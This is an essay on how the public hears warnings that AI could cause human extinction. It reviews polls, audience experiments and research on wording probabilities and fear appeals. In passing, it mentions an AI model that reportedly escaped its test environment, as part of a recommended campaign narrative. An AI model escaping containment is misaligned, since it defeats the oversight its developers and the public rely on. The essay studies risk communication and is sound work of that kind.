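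The Argument's staff favor an explanation of this kind, in which the danger seems theoretical to people until they see AI affecting their own lives. In the same poll, voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering or manufacturing, where workers already have the most contact with AI. Jain compares this with abortion. Polls had shown that ending *Roe v. Wade*, the Supreme Court decision that protected abortion rights, would be unpopular, but the damage to Republicans became clear only after the court overturned it. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the results with Jain, worries that only a crisis would make voters treat AI as urgent.

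Powerlessness probably also helps explain why people who are worried about AI do little about it. Miller told Foot that PauseAI asks for something easier than climate campaigners do, because nobody has to stop using energy. Companies only have to refrain from building the next generation of AI. But this also leaves ordinary people with very little to do. Someone worried about the climate can fly less, but someone worried about superintelligence won't slow its development by writing their own emails instead of using AI.

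Voting doesn't offer an obvious remedy either. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll in which 23% of Americans trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. A voter who trusts neither party on AI could be terrified of it and still choose a candidate based on health care policy.

People readily support action on AI when pollsters propose it. Quinnipiac's September poll found that 86% favored independent safety standards for AI even if these slowed development, according to EconoTimes. It also found that 72% opposed building an AI data center in their community. Gallup found that 30% of registered voters considered data-center construction extremely important to their vote for Congress. Tamilla Triantoro, a business professor at Quinnipiac, said AI faces a test of public acceptance "when it acquires a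 physical address". People who oppose a data center are often worried about electricity bills or noise, so their opposition isn't evidence that they fear extinction. But it does show that AI can become a voting issue when a project is nearby and a local council can block it.

The same gap exists for dangers that people understand literally, so it doesn't show that they mean the claim about AI as a metaphor. In 2023, 70% of Americans told YouGov that nuclear weapons were at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. Three years later, when the country was at war with Iran, Napolitan News Service asked respondents to name the most important issue. 3% named war and 5% named Iran, and the poll had no category for nuclear weapons. Only 1% named climate change, although most Americans say they worry about it.

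Nuclear history also shows that the gap between belief and action can close quickly. In June 1982, when tension between the United States and the Soviet Union was high, around a million people gathered in New York to demand a freeze on nuclear weapons. This was a specific demand that their own government could have acted on.

Careless and half-formed answers probably account for a good part of the 27%, since so many people also thought aliens might wipe us out. The rest could easily believe what they said and still vote based on the cost of living, because the danger seems distant and they have no obvious way to reduce it. Their priorities are therefore weak evidence that they thought the warning was exaggerated.

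### Whether researchers would stop

The same argument has more force against the people who build AI, because a researcher at Anthropic could resign tomorrow, while a voter can do little about the risk. If these researchers really thought AI might kill everyone, the argument goes, they would stop building it.

One reply is that somebody will build superintelligence anyway, so it had better be somebody careful. Whether this is a good reason to join the race depends on how a careful company would affect it. Suppose there is a 20% chance of extinction if a reckless company gets there first and 10% if a careful one does. A careful company with an even chance of winning lowers the overall risk from 20% to 15%. But an extra competitor may make everyone hurry. If that adds five points to both figures, the overall risk is back at 20% (½ × 25% + ½ × 15%), and if it adds more, the careful company has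 raised the risk. A person who sincerely fears extinction could therefore decide either to join or to stay out.

Another reply is that leaving changes little, because the company would soon hire a replacement. Hinton told The New York Times in 2023 that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that if he hadn't done his work, somebody else would have. As he seemed to recognize, people can use this excuse for almost any harmful job. It also leaves out the public attention a resignation can attract. Coxon's drew 169 million views, though an employee who resigns can't count on an audience that large.

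The replies also depend on what the researcher does. Hubinger works on alignment, so if his work is useful, the risk would rise if he left, unless someone equally good replaced him. Coxon worked on pretraining, which makes models more capable. Someone in that job who believes the warning finds it much harder to explain why they stay.

Both replies are convenient for people with well-paid jobs, and someone whose shares are worth millions has a motive not to examine them too closely. This is a reason to doubt the researchers' judgment more than their sincerity, because people often talk themselves into believing that what they want to do is right.

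Conduct is evidence of sincerity only to the extent that sincere and insincere people would behave differently. Suppose that in a given year 95% of AI researchers who privately dismiss the danger stay in their jobs, and 85% of those who fear it do. If an observer initially thinks a researcher is equally likely to be in either group, the chance that the researcher is sincere should fall only from 50% to 47% if the researcher stays (85 ÷ 180), but rise to 75% if the researcher leaves (15 ÷ 20). These percentages are invented, but the pattern holds whenever most people in both groups stay. Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project in 1944, after learning that Germany was no longer trying to build an atomic bomb. Most of his colleagues stayed, but this isn't usually taken to mean that they thought the bomb was harmless.

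Acts that involve a sacrifice or are done in private are better evidence of belief than staying in a job. Coxon gave up shares by resigning when he did, although he also gained worldwide attention. According to SmarterArticles, he told the BBC that colleagues were quietly making contingency plans and that some had looked at rural property. If he is right, their fear is genuine, because people who plan quietly aren't trying to impress investors. But a house in the country would be useless against a superintelligence that kills everyone, so someone who buys one as a precaution must expect at least some disasters, such as societal collapse, to leave survivors.

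Critics could also ask the companies to promise to stop if their rivals do, rather than to stop alone. A company that fears extinction but believes its rivals would carry on without it has a reason to keep building, but no obvious reason to refuse that promise. Protesters have asked for roughly this kind of commitment. In February, PauseAI wanted the chief executives to support a pause publicly, and the San Francisco marchers in March wanted companies to commit to pausing if the risks became too great, as Tech Newsday reports. If a company refused to make the conditional promise even with reliable ways to check that its rivals were keeping theirs, that would be a better reason to doubt its warnings than the fact that it keeps building.

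## Experiments on what warnings do to those who hear them

Polls and marches show what people think about AI, but not how they came to think it. Someone who tells a pollster that AI could end humanity may have got the idea from Coxon, from a film or from the question itself. To find out what a warning does, researchers can choose at random who hears it and compare those people with others who heard something else or nothing. Because the groups start out alike on average, the warning is the likely cause of any clear difference afterward. Questioning the same people before and after a warning is cheaper, but it makes other causes harder to rule out.

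### Extinction headlines and present harms

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of extinction makes people care less about the harms AI already causes. The two political scientists, from the University of Zurich, recruited 10,800 people through Prolific for three experiments between February and June 2024. All were Americans except for 1,500 Britons in the second experiment, and nobody took part twice. The experiments worked like this:

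1. The researchers took real headlines and opening lines about AI and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of The New York Times, so that the groups would differ in what they read about and not in how it was written.
2. One group read five headlines about existential threats, another read five about immediate harms, and a third read five about AI's benefits. A control group read none.
3. Participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. Only the third experiment used all three ratings.
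4. The researchers compared each group with the control group. If talk of extinction is a distraction, people who had just read about it should give immediate harms lower ratings.

The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The average would rise by 0.25 if one person in four moved up one point and nobody else changed their rating.

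Their effect on ratings of immediate harms was less consistent.

| What people rated about immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
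| Likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would make three or four of them look true, so they adjusted the p-values upward.

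Only the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment supports the critics. It just missed significance at the 5% level and didn't reappear in the third experiment, which is the better test because each person rated every statement instead of one picked at random from each category. The third experiment's unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies a standard error of about 0.15, so the true effect there probably lies between a rise of 0.4 points and a fall of 0.2, which would be a slight distraction.

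The experiments therefore largely rebut the claim that people who hear about extinction stop caring about bias or lost jobs. But the distraction argument is also about institutions, and reactions to headlines can't show how a government divides its budget. The EA Forum post *Attention on existential risk from AI likely hasn't* describes a dispute over resources as well as attention. Survey respondents can rate every danger as serious, while a legislature with limited time has to choose among them. Hoes was suitably modest in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussing long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present ones.

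The researchers don't seem to have hoped for this result. When Hoes announced it online, she called the extinction scenario "sci-fi doom". The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* calls that phrase obnoxious but accepts the finding, and points out that any bias the researchers had was probably against it.

### News stories and videos

The Existential Risk Observatory has also used its question about three possible causes of human extinction to test the effects of news coverage. The group ran these tests itself, and it campaigns to make the danger better known.

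*Paper summary the effectiveness of AI existential risk* describes the first test, in which Alexia Georgiadis surveyed 500 Americans and Dutch people in ten groups of 50 in December 2022. Participants answered questions before and after reading an article or watching a video. The material included television reports on Stephen Hawking's warnings and a video by the YouTube star PewDiePie. Afterward, an average of 40% of participants either named AI for the first time or moved it up their list, with results ranging from 26% to 64% depending on the article or video. Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

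In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory repeated the test with 350 Americans and seven new items. An Economist item on how to stop AI "going rogue" led 52% to name AI or rank it higher, compared with about 30% for each of two Fox News items. A Time article by Yudkowsky calling for AI development to be shut down raised the average estimate of the chance of extinction the most, by 11 points. Concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

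The group suggests that trusted outlets have more effect, since more than 80% of participants had some trust in The Economist but only about 58% in Fox. But the items also differed in content, since the Fox video was about the White House's response to concerns about AI rather than AI going rogue. To isolate the effect of trust, the group would have had to show the same report under two different logos. And with only 50 people per item, chance could easily produce a gap of almost 20 points.

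A bigger weakness is that neither test had a control group. Someone who watches a video about AI wiping out humanity and is then asked to list causes of extinction can guess which answer interests the researchers, or may name AI only because it is fresh in their mind. Georgiadis didn't check how long the effect lasted, though she cites earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted.

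The April 2023 participants also said whether AI laboratories should stop training more advanced systems for at least six months. According to *Unveiling the American public opinion on AI moratorium*, the share who answered "yes" or "maybe" rose from 61% to 73%. Only 24% had said "yes" beforehand, so most of the initial support was tentative.

Noah Wilson reports a larger response on the EA Forum. After three minutes of material on catastrophic risks, 79% of respondents said they had become more concerned and 80% more supportive of federal regulation. But these respondents were judging their own change of mind, and people who have just been warned may feel they ought to report one.

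In *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid*, Tabi Ward's team gave 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia a short story about a risk such as deepfakes, harmful chatbots or AI-designed chemical weapons. One version of each story followed a single victim, and the other gave statistics on the size of the problem. All the stories raised concern, but those about a single victim raised it more, apparently because readers found them more vivid. The most effective story, about someone hurt by an AI-designed nerve agent, was the only one that hadn't come from real news.

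### One evening at Harvard

The talk on Soares's book at Harvard on March 11, 2026, was a much longer warning than a headline or a video. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then spent 35 minutes questioning him and raising counterarguments, and the last 13 minutes went to the audience. About 180 people came, and Kestin and Soares matched surveys from before and after the talk for 89 of them.

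Attendees chose among seven ranges for the chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, because 54 of the 89 attendees didn't change their answer. Another 29 raised their estimate and six lowered it.

| How much they said they had already heard | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
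|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The last row is based on two people. The share who felt very or completely confident in their estimate rose from 17% to 28%, and newcomers gained the most confidence. Agreement that reducing the risk should be a global priority was already 93%, which left little room for an increase, and it rose to 96%.

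The audience was far from typical. Kestin and Soares note that 70% of American voters agreed with the same statement in a 2023 poll, as did about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The median of 60–80% is therefore no evidence of what the public would think after hearing Soares. The change in each person's answer is more informative. Only an hour passed between the two answers, and hardly any outside news could have reached the audience in that time, so something about the evening changed their answers.

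Without a control group, nobody can tell what made the audience report more worry after the talk. It could have been the argument, the mood of the room, or a feeling that one ought to be more worried after such a talk. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that social pressure may have contributed, though the survey was anonymous. Surveying a second audience that had listened to a critic of the book for an hour would have helped separate these explanations.

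Two details of the survey could exaggerate the results. Forty people filled in the first form but couldn't be matched to a second one, and some of them may have left early because they were unimpressed. If none of the 40 changed their minds, the share who moved up falls from 33% to 22% (29 ÷ 129). Attendees also rated their earlier familiarity only after the talk. Someone who had just learned a lot might conclude that they had known little before, which would make newcomers look more persuadable than they are. Soares had an interest in the outcome, since he gave the talk and co-wrote both the book and the study.

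### Extinction against jobs, children and weapons

Campaigners want to know which danger to talk about, and two large tests have compared extinction with other dangers. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and tested them in a survey of 1,063 Americans on October 20–21, 2025. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition.

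Messages about jobs did best, closely followed by messages about children. Weapons of mass destruction, the theme closest to misuse, ranked in the middle and appealed most to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Extinction ranked last overall, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

This method only ranks messages against each other, so one theme would have come last even if all 18 messages had been powerful. The result therefore doesn't show that warnings of extinction have no effect. Three messages are also a small sample of what someone could say on a theme, and a single unpopular line about an AI therapist lowered the result for the whole mental-health theme. The paper names no funder. Its authors work for the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and they want to build public pressure for regulation.

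Trippenbach and colleagues think messages about extinction did badly because reminders of death make people defensive, because people underestimate how fast exponential growth is, and because nobody has experienced an AI takeover. They concede that they have no direct evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI. Extinction may have come last for simpler reasons, such as some respondents taking the messages for hype, or others believing them but feeling that a petition would be useless.

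In a British trial in March 2026, the research group Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different dangers and then measured their willingness to act. According to the LessWrong post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, environmental harm scored 100 on the lab's index, job loss 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. Because the top score is exactly 100, the lab probably scaled the other scores relative to it, in which case the 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people were willing to act. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, which is better evidence of willingness to act than a stated intention.

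Extinction ranked last in both tests, but jobs ranked first in the American test and in the middle in the British one. The tests differed in country, date and method, any of which could explain why jobs ranked differently.

Social Change Lab had asked for $52,750 to run experiments of this kind in both countries, in a proposal on the crowdfunding site Manifund titled *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. Donors to the lab's general work over the previous year included the craigslist Charitable Fund, the Joseph Rowntree Foundation and the Joseph Rowntree Reform Trust. Its founder had worked extensively with the climate protest group Extinction Rebellion. The lab registered the trial in advance, and these ties don't discredit it, but its purpose was to find out what mobilizes people.

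Neither test seems to have had a separate message about losing control of AI, though the messages Engagious played to its focus groups that summer did include AI that threatens humans "all-by-itself". Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) recommends a story that starts with jobs, data centers and harm to children, moves on to the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment, and only then reaches future catastrophes. A test of one long story can't show how effective any part of it would be alone.

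### More worry, but about what?

All these researchers measured how worried people became, how likely they thought a disaster was, or what they were willing to do about it. None asked people what they thought the warning meant, so someone who had misunderstood it, or didn't think the speaker meant it, could have given the same answer as someone who had understood it.

| Study | What participants judged | Who could give the same answer |
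|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | AI's capability to cause harm, and the harm's likelihood and impact | Someone who pictured an army using AI as a weapon |
| Existential Risk Observatory | Causes of extinction, and the chance that AI brings it about | Someone who thought the speaker was exaggerating a real danger |
| Kestin and Soares | The chance of extinction or severe disempowerment | Someone who expects to live comfortably under AI rule |
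| Trippenbach and colleagues | Which message would most move them to act | Someone who took extinction for hype, or who believed it and felt helpless |
| Social Change Lab's trial | Willingness to act, and a petition | Someone who signed because of jobs |

How worried people are can be a poor guide to whether they understood a warning. Taking a warning literally is a belief about what the speaker is claiming, while worry depends on what the listener believes about the world. Trump, for example, seems to have understood the warning and dismissed it. Someone who hears "AI will kill us all" as a remark about layoffs and lies awake over their job is more worried than Trump but has misunderstood.

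Suppose 100 people hear one wording of the warning and 80 take it literally. Of those 80, 20 become more worried, and nobody else does. Another 100 people hear a different wording, which only 20 take literally. Five of those 20 become more worried, along with 15 others who think the warning is about unemployment. The two wordings would look equally effective in a survey about worry, although four times as many people understood the first.

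The Existential Risk Observatory came closest to measuring whether people understood the warning literally when it asked them for the chance that AI will cause human extinction. People who raise their estimate have at least considered extinction. But the estimate is their own forecast, so a reader who fully understood Yudkowsky's article and thought it was nonsense would not have raised it.

In Hoes and Gilardi's third experiment, participants rated the impact of existential risks, if they came about, as roughly equal to that of immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This hints that they may not have had everyone's death in mind, since the rating would be very strange if they had. However, someone who had already given job losses a nine on the ten-point scale had little room to rate extinction higher.

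A commenter under the post on Ward's experiment raised the same problem, writing that concern is a reasonable stand-in for success only if people have also understood something true about the world. A commenter on Georgiadis's study didn't want success to mean that more people had a new nightmare, and someone else proposed asking people whether society should fund research to make AI safer. That measure wouldn't count fear as success, but people can support safety research for many reasons, so it wouldn't show what they had understood either.

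### The experiment nobody has run

To find out whether people take the warning literally, researchers would have to vary its wording at random and ask participants what the speaker meant. No published experiment on AI seems to have done this, but *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) includes one part of such an experiment. Participants read packets of text about AI and rated their agreement with statements about humans losing control of it. They also wrote about AI in their own words, so that the researchers could see whether the packets' language had affected how they described it.

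In the missing experiment, one group might read "AI will destroy the world", another "AI could kill every human being", and a third that there is a one in ten chance of this by 2050. The researchers would also vary the speaker, perhaps using an employee of an AI company and a retired professor, because people judge whether a warning is sincere partly by who gives it. The Institute for Family Studies' *The artificial politics of artificial intelligence* instead removed the names from public figures' remarks about AI before showing them to American voters, which is sensible when the aim is to compare messages.

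The first question should be open-ended, such as "What is this person saying could happen?", because a list of answers would suggest ideas to people. Coders who didn't know which wording each person had seen would then sort the replies.

After that, participants could judge whether the speaker's warning had come true in each of several imaginary futures. In one, AI systems run the world in 2050 and eight billion people live in comfort. In another, everyone is alive and humans are in charge, but half of all jobs have gone. Anyone who answered "yes" to either wouldn't have understood the warning as a claim about extinction. Participants would separately say whether they think the speaker believes the warning, and only at the end would they say whether they believe it themselves and how much it worries them.

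The researchers would also need to check that their questions work. They could give one group a surgeon's statement that an operation has a one in ten chance of killing the patient, and another group a student's complaint that exams will be the death of her. If the answers didn't show that people took the surgeon literally and thought the student was exaggerating, the questions would be no use for studying claims about AI.

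Recruiting people for such an experiment, with six wordings, would cost less than $20,000 at the rate Social Change Lab budgeted. Researchers would need about 385 people per wording (7.84 × 0.49 ÷ 0.1²) to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a wording that 50% of people take literally and one that 60% do. Six wordings would take about 2,300 people, fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited for any of their experiments.

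The results could also test the explanation based on Grice, in which listeners who find extinction absurd conclude that the speaker must be exaggerating. Researchers would ask participants a week beforehand how plausible they find extinction from AI. If this explanation is right, the people who find extinction least plausible should be the most likely to say that the speaker doesn't mean it. If they say instead that the speaker means it but is wrong, they have understood the warning and disagree with it.

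## How to state the risk so that it is understood as meant

Nobody has tested which wording leads people to take the claim about AI literally, so anyone writing a warning now has to rely on research from other fields. Climate scientists have studied how people understand uncertain forecasts, and health researchers have studied the effects of campaigns that deliberately frighten people.

### What outsiders hear in "10%"

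The figure in Hubinger's post, more than 10%, may be less precise than it looks. Axios noted that insiders can use such a figure as shorthand for deep uncertainty, while outsiders hear a safety alarm.

Valentine (2026) argues in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"* that most people meet probabilities in rain forecasts, surgery odds and polls, where somebody followed a known procedure to get the number. So when an expert gives a probability in their own field, listeners assume it came from a procedure too. Valentine imagines a financial adviser who puts the chance of a portfolio going bust at 0.05% and later admits to having guessed. The client would be angry even if the guess was honest.

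People also lose the details around a number as they repeat it. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, gives Hubinger's figure as the chance of destruction by 2030, though his decade runs to 2036. Cantrill (2026), in *The contagion of fear*, attributes the figure to both Hubinger and Coxon, though Coxon gave no number. Both were writing critically about the claim, so casual readers probably did worse. Hubinger's post also left out a condition. According to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*, he later clarified that he considered today's models low risk and was worried about future AI that repeatedly improves itself.

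### Whether to give a number at all

Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argues that giving a probability of extinction from AI implies expertise and evidence, and that the people who give one have neither. During the COVID pandemic, epidemiologists had earlier outbreaks to compare and knew a good deal about the biology. But nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a record of predicting one. Gold, who builds infrastructure for AI, still wants researchers to warn people and explain how things could go wrong, but without giving a percentage.

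Cantrill, who builds computers, objects to the alarm itself. In his first year at university, he and some friends ran into a crowded computer lab and shouted that a virus was spreading. Students yanked out cables and lost their work, and some didn't believe him when he said it was a prank. He concludes that the public has to trust specialists about technology it can't check, and that fear spreads more easily than any evidence that follows. Specialists should therefore be most careful when they raise an alarm. Unlike Cantrill, Hubinger apparently believes his warning, but a sincere false alarm can do just as much damage.

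In Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), Hinton concedes that people who give such estimates are "just giving you their gut feeling". Shendruk calls the number "a hunch with a percent sign" and adds that averaging hunches doesn't turn them into data. In a 2022 exercise with 169 experts in AI and forecasting, estimates of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from 0% to about 75% in nearly every group.

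However, if nobody has the expertise to say the chance is 10%, nobody has the expertise to say it is negligible either. A writer who leaves out the number is still guessing, but the guess is harder for readers to see.

The main argument for stating the risk as a number is that vague wording can hide disagreement. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, recalls the complaint of Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, that many experts make predictions too vague for anyone to hold them to account. Harford also describes a project Tetlock is part of, in which AI forecasters estimate the chance of various disasters. They put the chance that AI kills about a billion people by 2050 at less than 5%. Killing everyone would include killing a billion, so their chance of extinction by 2036 must also be below 5%, while Hubinger's is above 10%. Both might describe the risk as "a small but serious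 chance" and seem to agree, but with the numbers, readers can see that they disagree and ask why.

A probability is most useful when its author shows how they reached it. Robins (2025), in *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, set out every assumption so that readers could say which ones they rejected. A sequel a year later, *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, explains that the original method assigned probabilities to 11 claims, which together gave about 37.5%. That seemed far too high, so the author adjusted for biases and omissions and arrived at 3.38%, slightly above the figure in the first title. The adjustment cut the odds by a factor of about 17 (0.6 ÷ 0.035). Readers can see where they disagree and that the estimate is too rough for its decimal places to be meaningful.

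In *Science and speculation*, Cotra (2026) writes that she is very worried about the risk but has some sympathy with the view that these probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy. She compares science to a court, which excludes rumors even when they are informative, because people who disagree need a shared standard of proof. A researcher can therefore give an honest estimate that isn't enough to justify a law. But such standards take a long time to meet. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much human carbon dioxide would warm the planet, and by Cotra's reckoning scientists took about eighty years to reach a consensus.

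Valentine lists four imperfect ways to avoid sounding falsely exact. *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* uses a fifth, arguing that even a 1% chance would justify precautions.

| Wording | Drawback |
|---|---|
| "There are no good models for this, but if I had to give a number, it would be 20%" | People who quote it often drop the first half |
| "A small but serious chance" | Nobody learns the speaker's estimate |
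| The median answer from a survey of researchers | It isn't the speaker's own view |
| No number, only that the risk is far too high | It conveys very little |
| "Even a 1% chance would be too much" | Listeners may think the speaker's estimate is 1% |

Anyone who quotes the 2023 survey of AI researchers should also remember that it has no figure for extinction alone.

### What "unlikely" means to different people

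The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarizes climate research for governments, uses a fixed vocabulary for probabilities. "Unlikely" means a chance below 33%, and "very unlikely" means a chance below 10%. A speaker who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 12% could therefore use the IPCC's terms and say that AI is "unlikely" to kill everyone, which most listeners would find reassuring.

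Budescu (2016), in a summary for the IPCC, describes a study of how the public interprets these words, with 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. People consistently took the words to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, so "very unlikely" sounded more probable than it should and "very likely" less probable. If the same happens with AI, a researcher who puts extinction at 2% and calls it "very unlikely" will sound more worried than they are, and Yudkowsky's "vanishingly unlikely" chance that an AI's goals would match ours will sound less hopeless than he means.

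Budescu and his colleagues had earlier found that Americans also interpreted the words differently depending on their ideology and their views about climate change. Numbers don't entirely solve this problem. *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability* describes an experiment in which everyone read that a traveler had a 30% chance of catching mild malaria. Some thought the trip was to Calcutta, others to Honolulu. The Calcutta group tended to describe the chance in stronger words, and later remembered a higher number. Someone who finds extinction from AI absurd may likewise hear "10%" and remember a lower number.

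The most effective remedy in the climate studies was to put the word and the number together, as in "very unlikely (less than 10%)". This brought people's interpretations closer to the intended ones and helped them tell the terms apart, with similar results across countries. Giving readers a separate conversion table was much less effective. Defining "existential catastrophe" in a footnote would probably also be less effective than naming the outcome in the sentence itself.

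Ranges cause a different misunderstanding. Shaping Tomorrow's World's *Communicating about Uncertainty in Climate Change, Part II* points out that "between 10% and 90%" can mean that every expert is unsure, or that some experts say 10% and others 90%. The range of p(doom) estimates is wide largely because experts disagree with each other. The safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.99%, while LeCun thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Saying that experts disagree sharply is more informative than giving the range alone.

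All of this research is about climate reports, medicine and similar subjects. No published study seems to have repeated it with a claim about extinction from AI, which listeners may find much harder to believe than a forecast about rainfall.

### Fear, and something to do about it

Health campaigners have long argued about whether to scare people. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* notes that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favors frightening messages, while the Drug Free Action Alliance considers them ineffective.

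*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined experiments on 248 separate samples, totaling 27,372 people. On average, more frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behavior in the desired direction by 0.29 standard deviations. If responses follow a bell curve, then about 58% of the time, a random person who saw the frightening message would be more persuaded than a random person who didn't, compared with 50% if the message had no effect.

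The effect was 0.43 when the message also said that people could take the recommended action or that it would work, and 0.21 when it didn't. Messages that recommended a single action, such as getting vaccinated, also outperformed those that recommended a lasting habit. Very frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones, though this comparison used only 21 samples. The team found no circumstances in which fear reliably backfired. It also found no support for three predictions about messages that mention death. This is some evidence against Trippenbach and colleagues' suggestion that extinction messages did badly because reminders of death make people defensive.

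An earlier and stricter analysis, *Threatening communication*, was less favorable to fear. It included only six experiments, all of which measured behavior and varied the threat independently of people's ability to deal with it. In those, a threat changed behavior only when people felt able to act. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one measured behavior, and in that one the frightening version made no difference to how many people got a tetanus vaccine. There is therefore much better evidence that fear changes what people say than that it changes what they do. But the analyses agree that a warning works better with a remedy.

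*Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* sets out a common explanation, which is that frightened people who think they can act try to deal with the danger, while those who feel helpless try to deal with their fear by avoiding the subject, playing down the threat or rejecting the message. Deciding that the speaker is exaggerating would be an easy way to do the latter. A warning without a remedy might therefore lead some listeners to take the claim as rhetoric, though nobody has tested this with warnings about AI.

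In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) says frankly that he had resisted reading about the subject because he was afraid of what it would oblige him to do. If he came to believe that there was a 30% chance of AI killing everyone within five years, he wondered, could he look his small grandson in the face without making a big effort to prevent it? He began to read seriously after a colleague, Jacob Tsimerman, asked him to advise a new institute that applies mathematics to AI safety. This is only one person's story, but Tsimerman had offered him something he was well qualified to do.

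Most people who hear a warning about AI aren't offered anything they can do to protect themselves. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, complained that Coxon didn't tell people what they were supposed to do. Coxon had mentioned a temporary ban, but a reader can't impose one. A doctor can recommend a test or a vaccine that protects the patient directly, while someone warning about AI can at best ask people to support a particular law and hope that enough others do the same. The health findings may not apply to that kind of action. Only 13 of the 248 samples dealt with the environment or society, and the average effect in those was 0.24.

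### Two ways to arrive at 10%

Suppose a researcher says there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years. The figures are illustrative. The researcher could mean at least two things.

In one picture, the risk is the same every year. If r is the yearly risk, the chance of surviving ten years is (1 − r)¹⁰, so

1 − (1 − r)¹⁰ = 0.10

r = 1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 0.0105, or about 1.05% a year.

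A 10% risk spread evenly over ten years is slightly more than 1% a year, because each year's risk applies only if everyone has survived the years before. If the same yearly risk continued for 25 years, the total would be about 23%, so "a 10% chance" means little without a stated period.

In the other picture, the danger comes only from superintelligence. The researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that someone builds it within ten years, and a 20% chance that it then kills everyone before the ten years are up:

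0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10.

The two pictures imply different things about what people should watch for and do. After five safe years, a researcher with the first picture would put the risk over the remaining five at about 5%. A researcher with the second would want to know how close anyone was to superintelligence. The estimate would be around 20% if someone had just built it, and zero if it was clearly out of reach before the deadline.

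The second picture also shows two ways to reduce the danger. Halving the chance that anyone builds superintelligence would cut the total to 5% (0.25 × 0.2), and so would halving the chance that it kills everyone if built (0.5 × 0.1). "About 1% a year", by contrast, suggests a natural hazard, like the cosmic dice Amodei complained about.

The choice of period also affects how alarming the number sounds. "About 1% a year" sounds tolerable, but Hubinger's figure sounds alarming when Cantrill restates it as the chance that a newborn will die before middle school. A speaker can pick either to suit their purpose, so it is fairer to give the total risk and the whole period it covers.

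### Rewriting the sentence

A listener needs five more details to know what a speaker means by "AI will destroy the world." The details below are for a speaker who holds the second picture, and the figures are again illustrative.

| What to add | Wording | Misunderstanding it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | "kill every human being" | That the speaker means unemployment, or a collapse with survivors |
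| Period | "by the end of 2036" | That the speaker means next year, or some day |
| Condition | "if someone builds AI far more capable than people" | That today's chatbots are about to kill us |
| Probability | "a one in ten chance (10%)" | That "could" means "will" |
| Basis | "my own judgment, which nobody can calculate" | That the number comes from data or a model |

Together they make something like this:

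> I think there is a 10% chance that AI will kill every human being by the end of 2036. I'd put the chance that someone builds AI far more capable than people by then at 50%, and the chance that it kills everyone if they do at 20%. These numbers are my judgment. Nobody can calculate them, and other researchers give much lower and much higher ones.

It would be sensible to add one thing the audience can do, if the speaker believes it would help. Inventing a remedy to make the message more persuasive would be as misleading as inventing the number.

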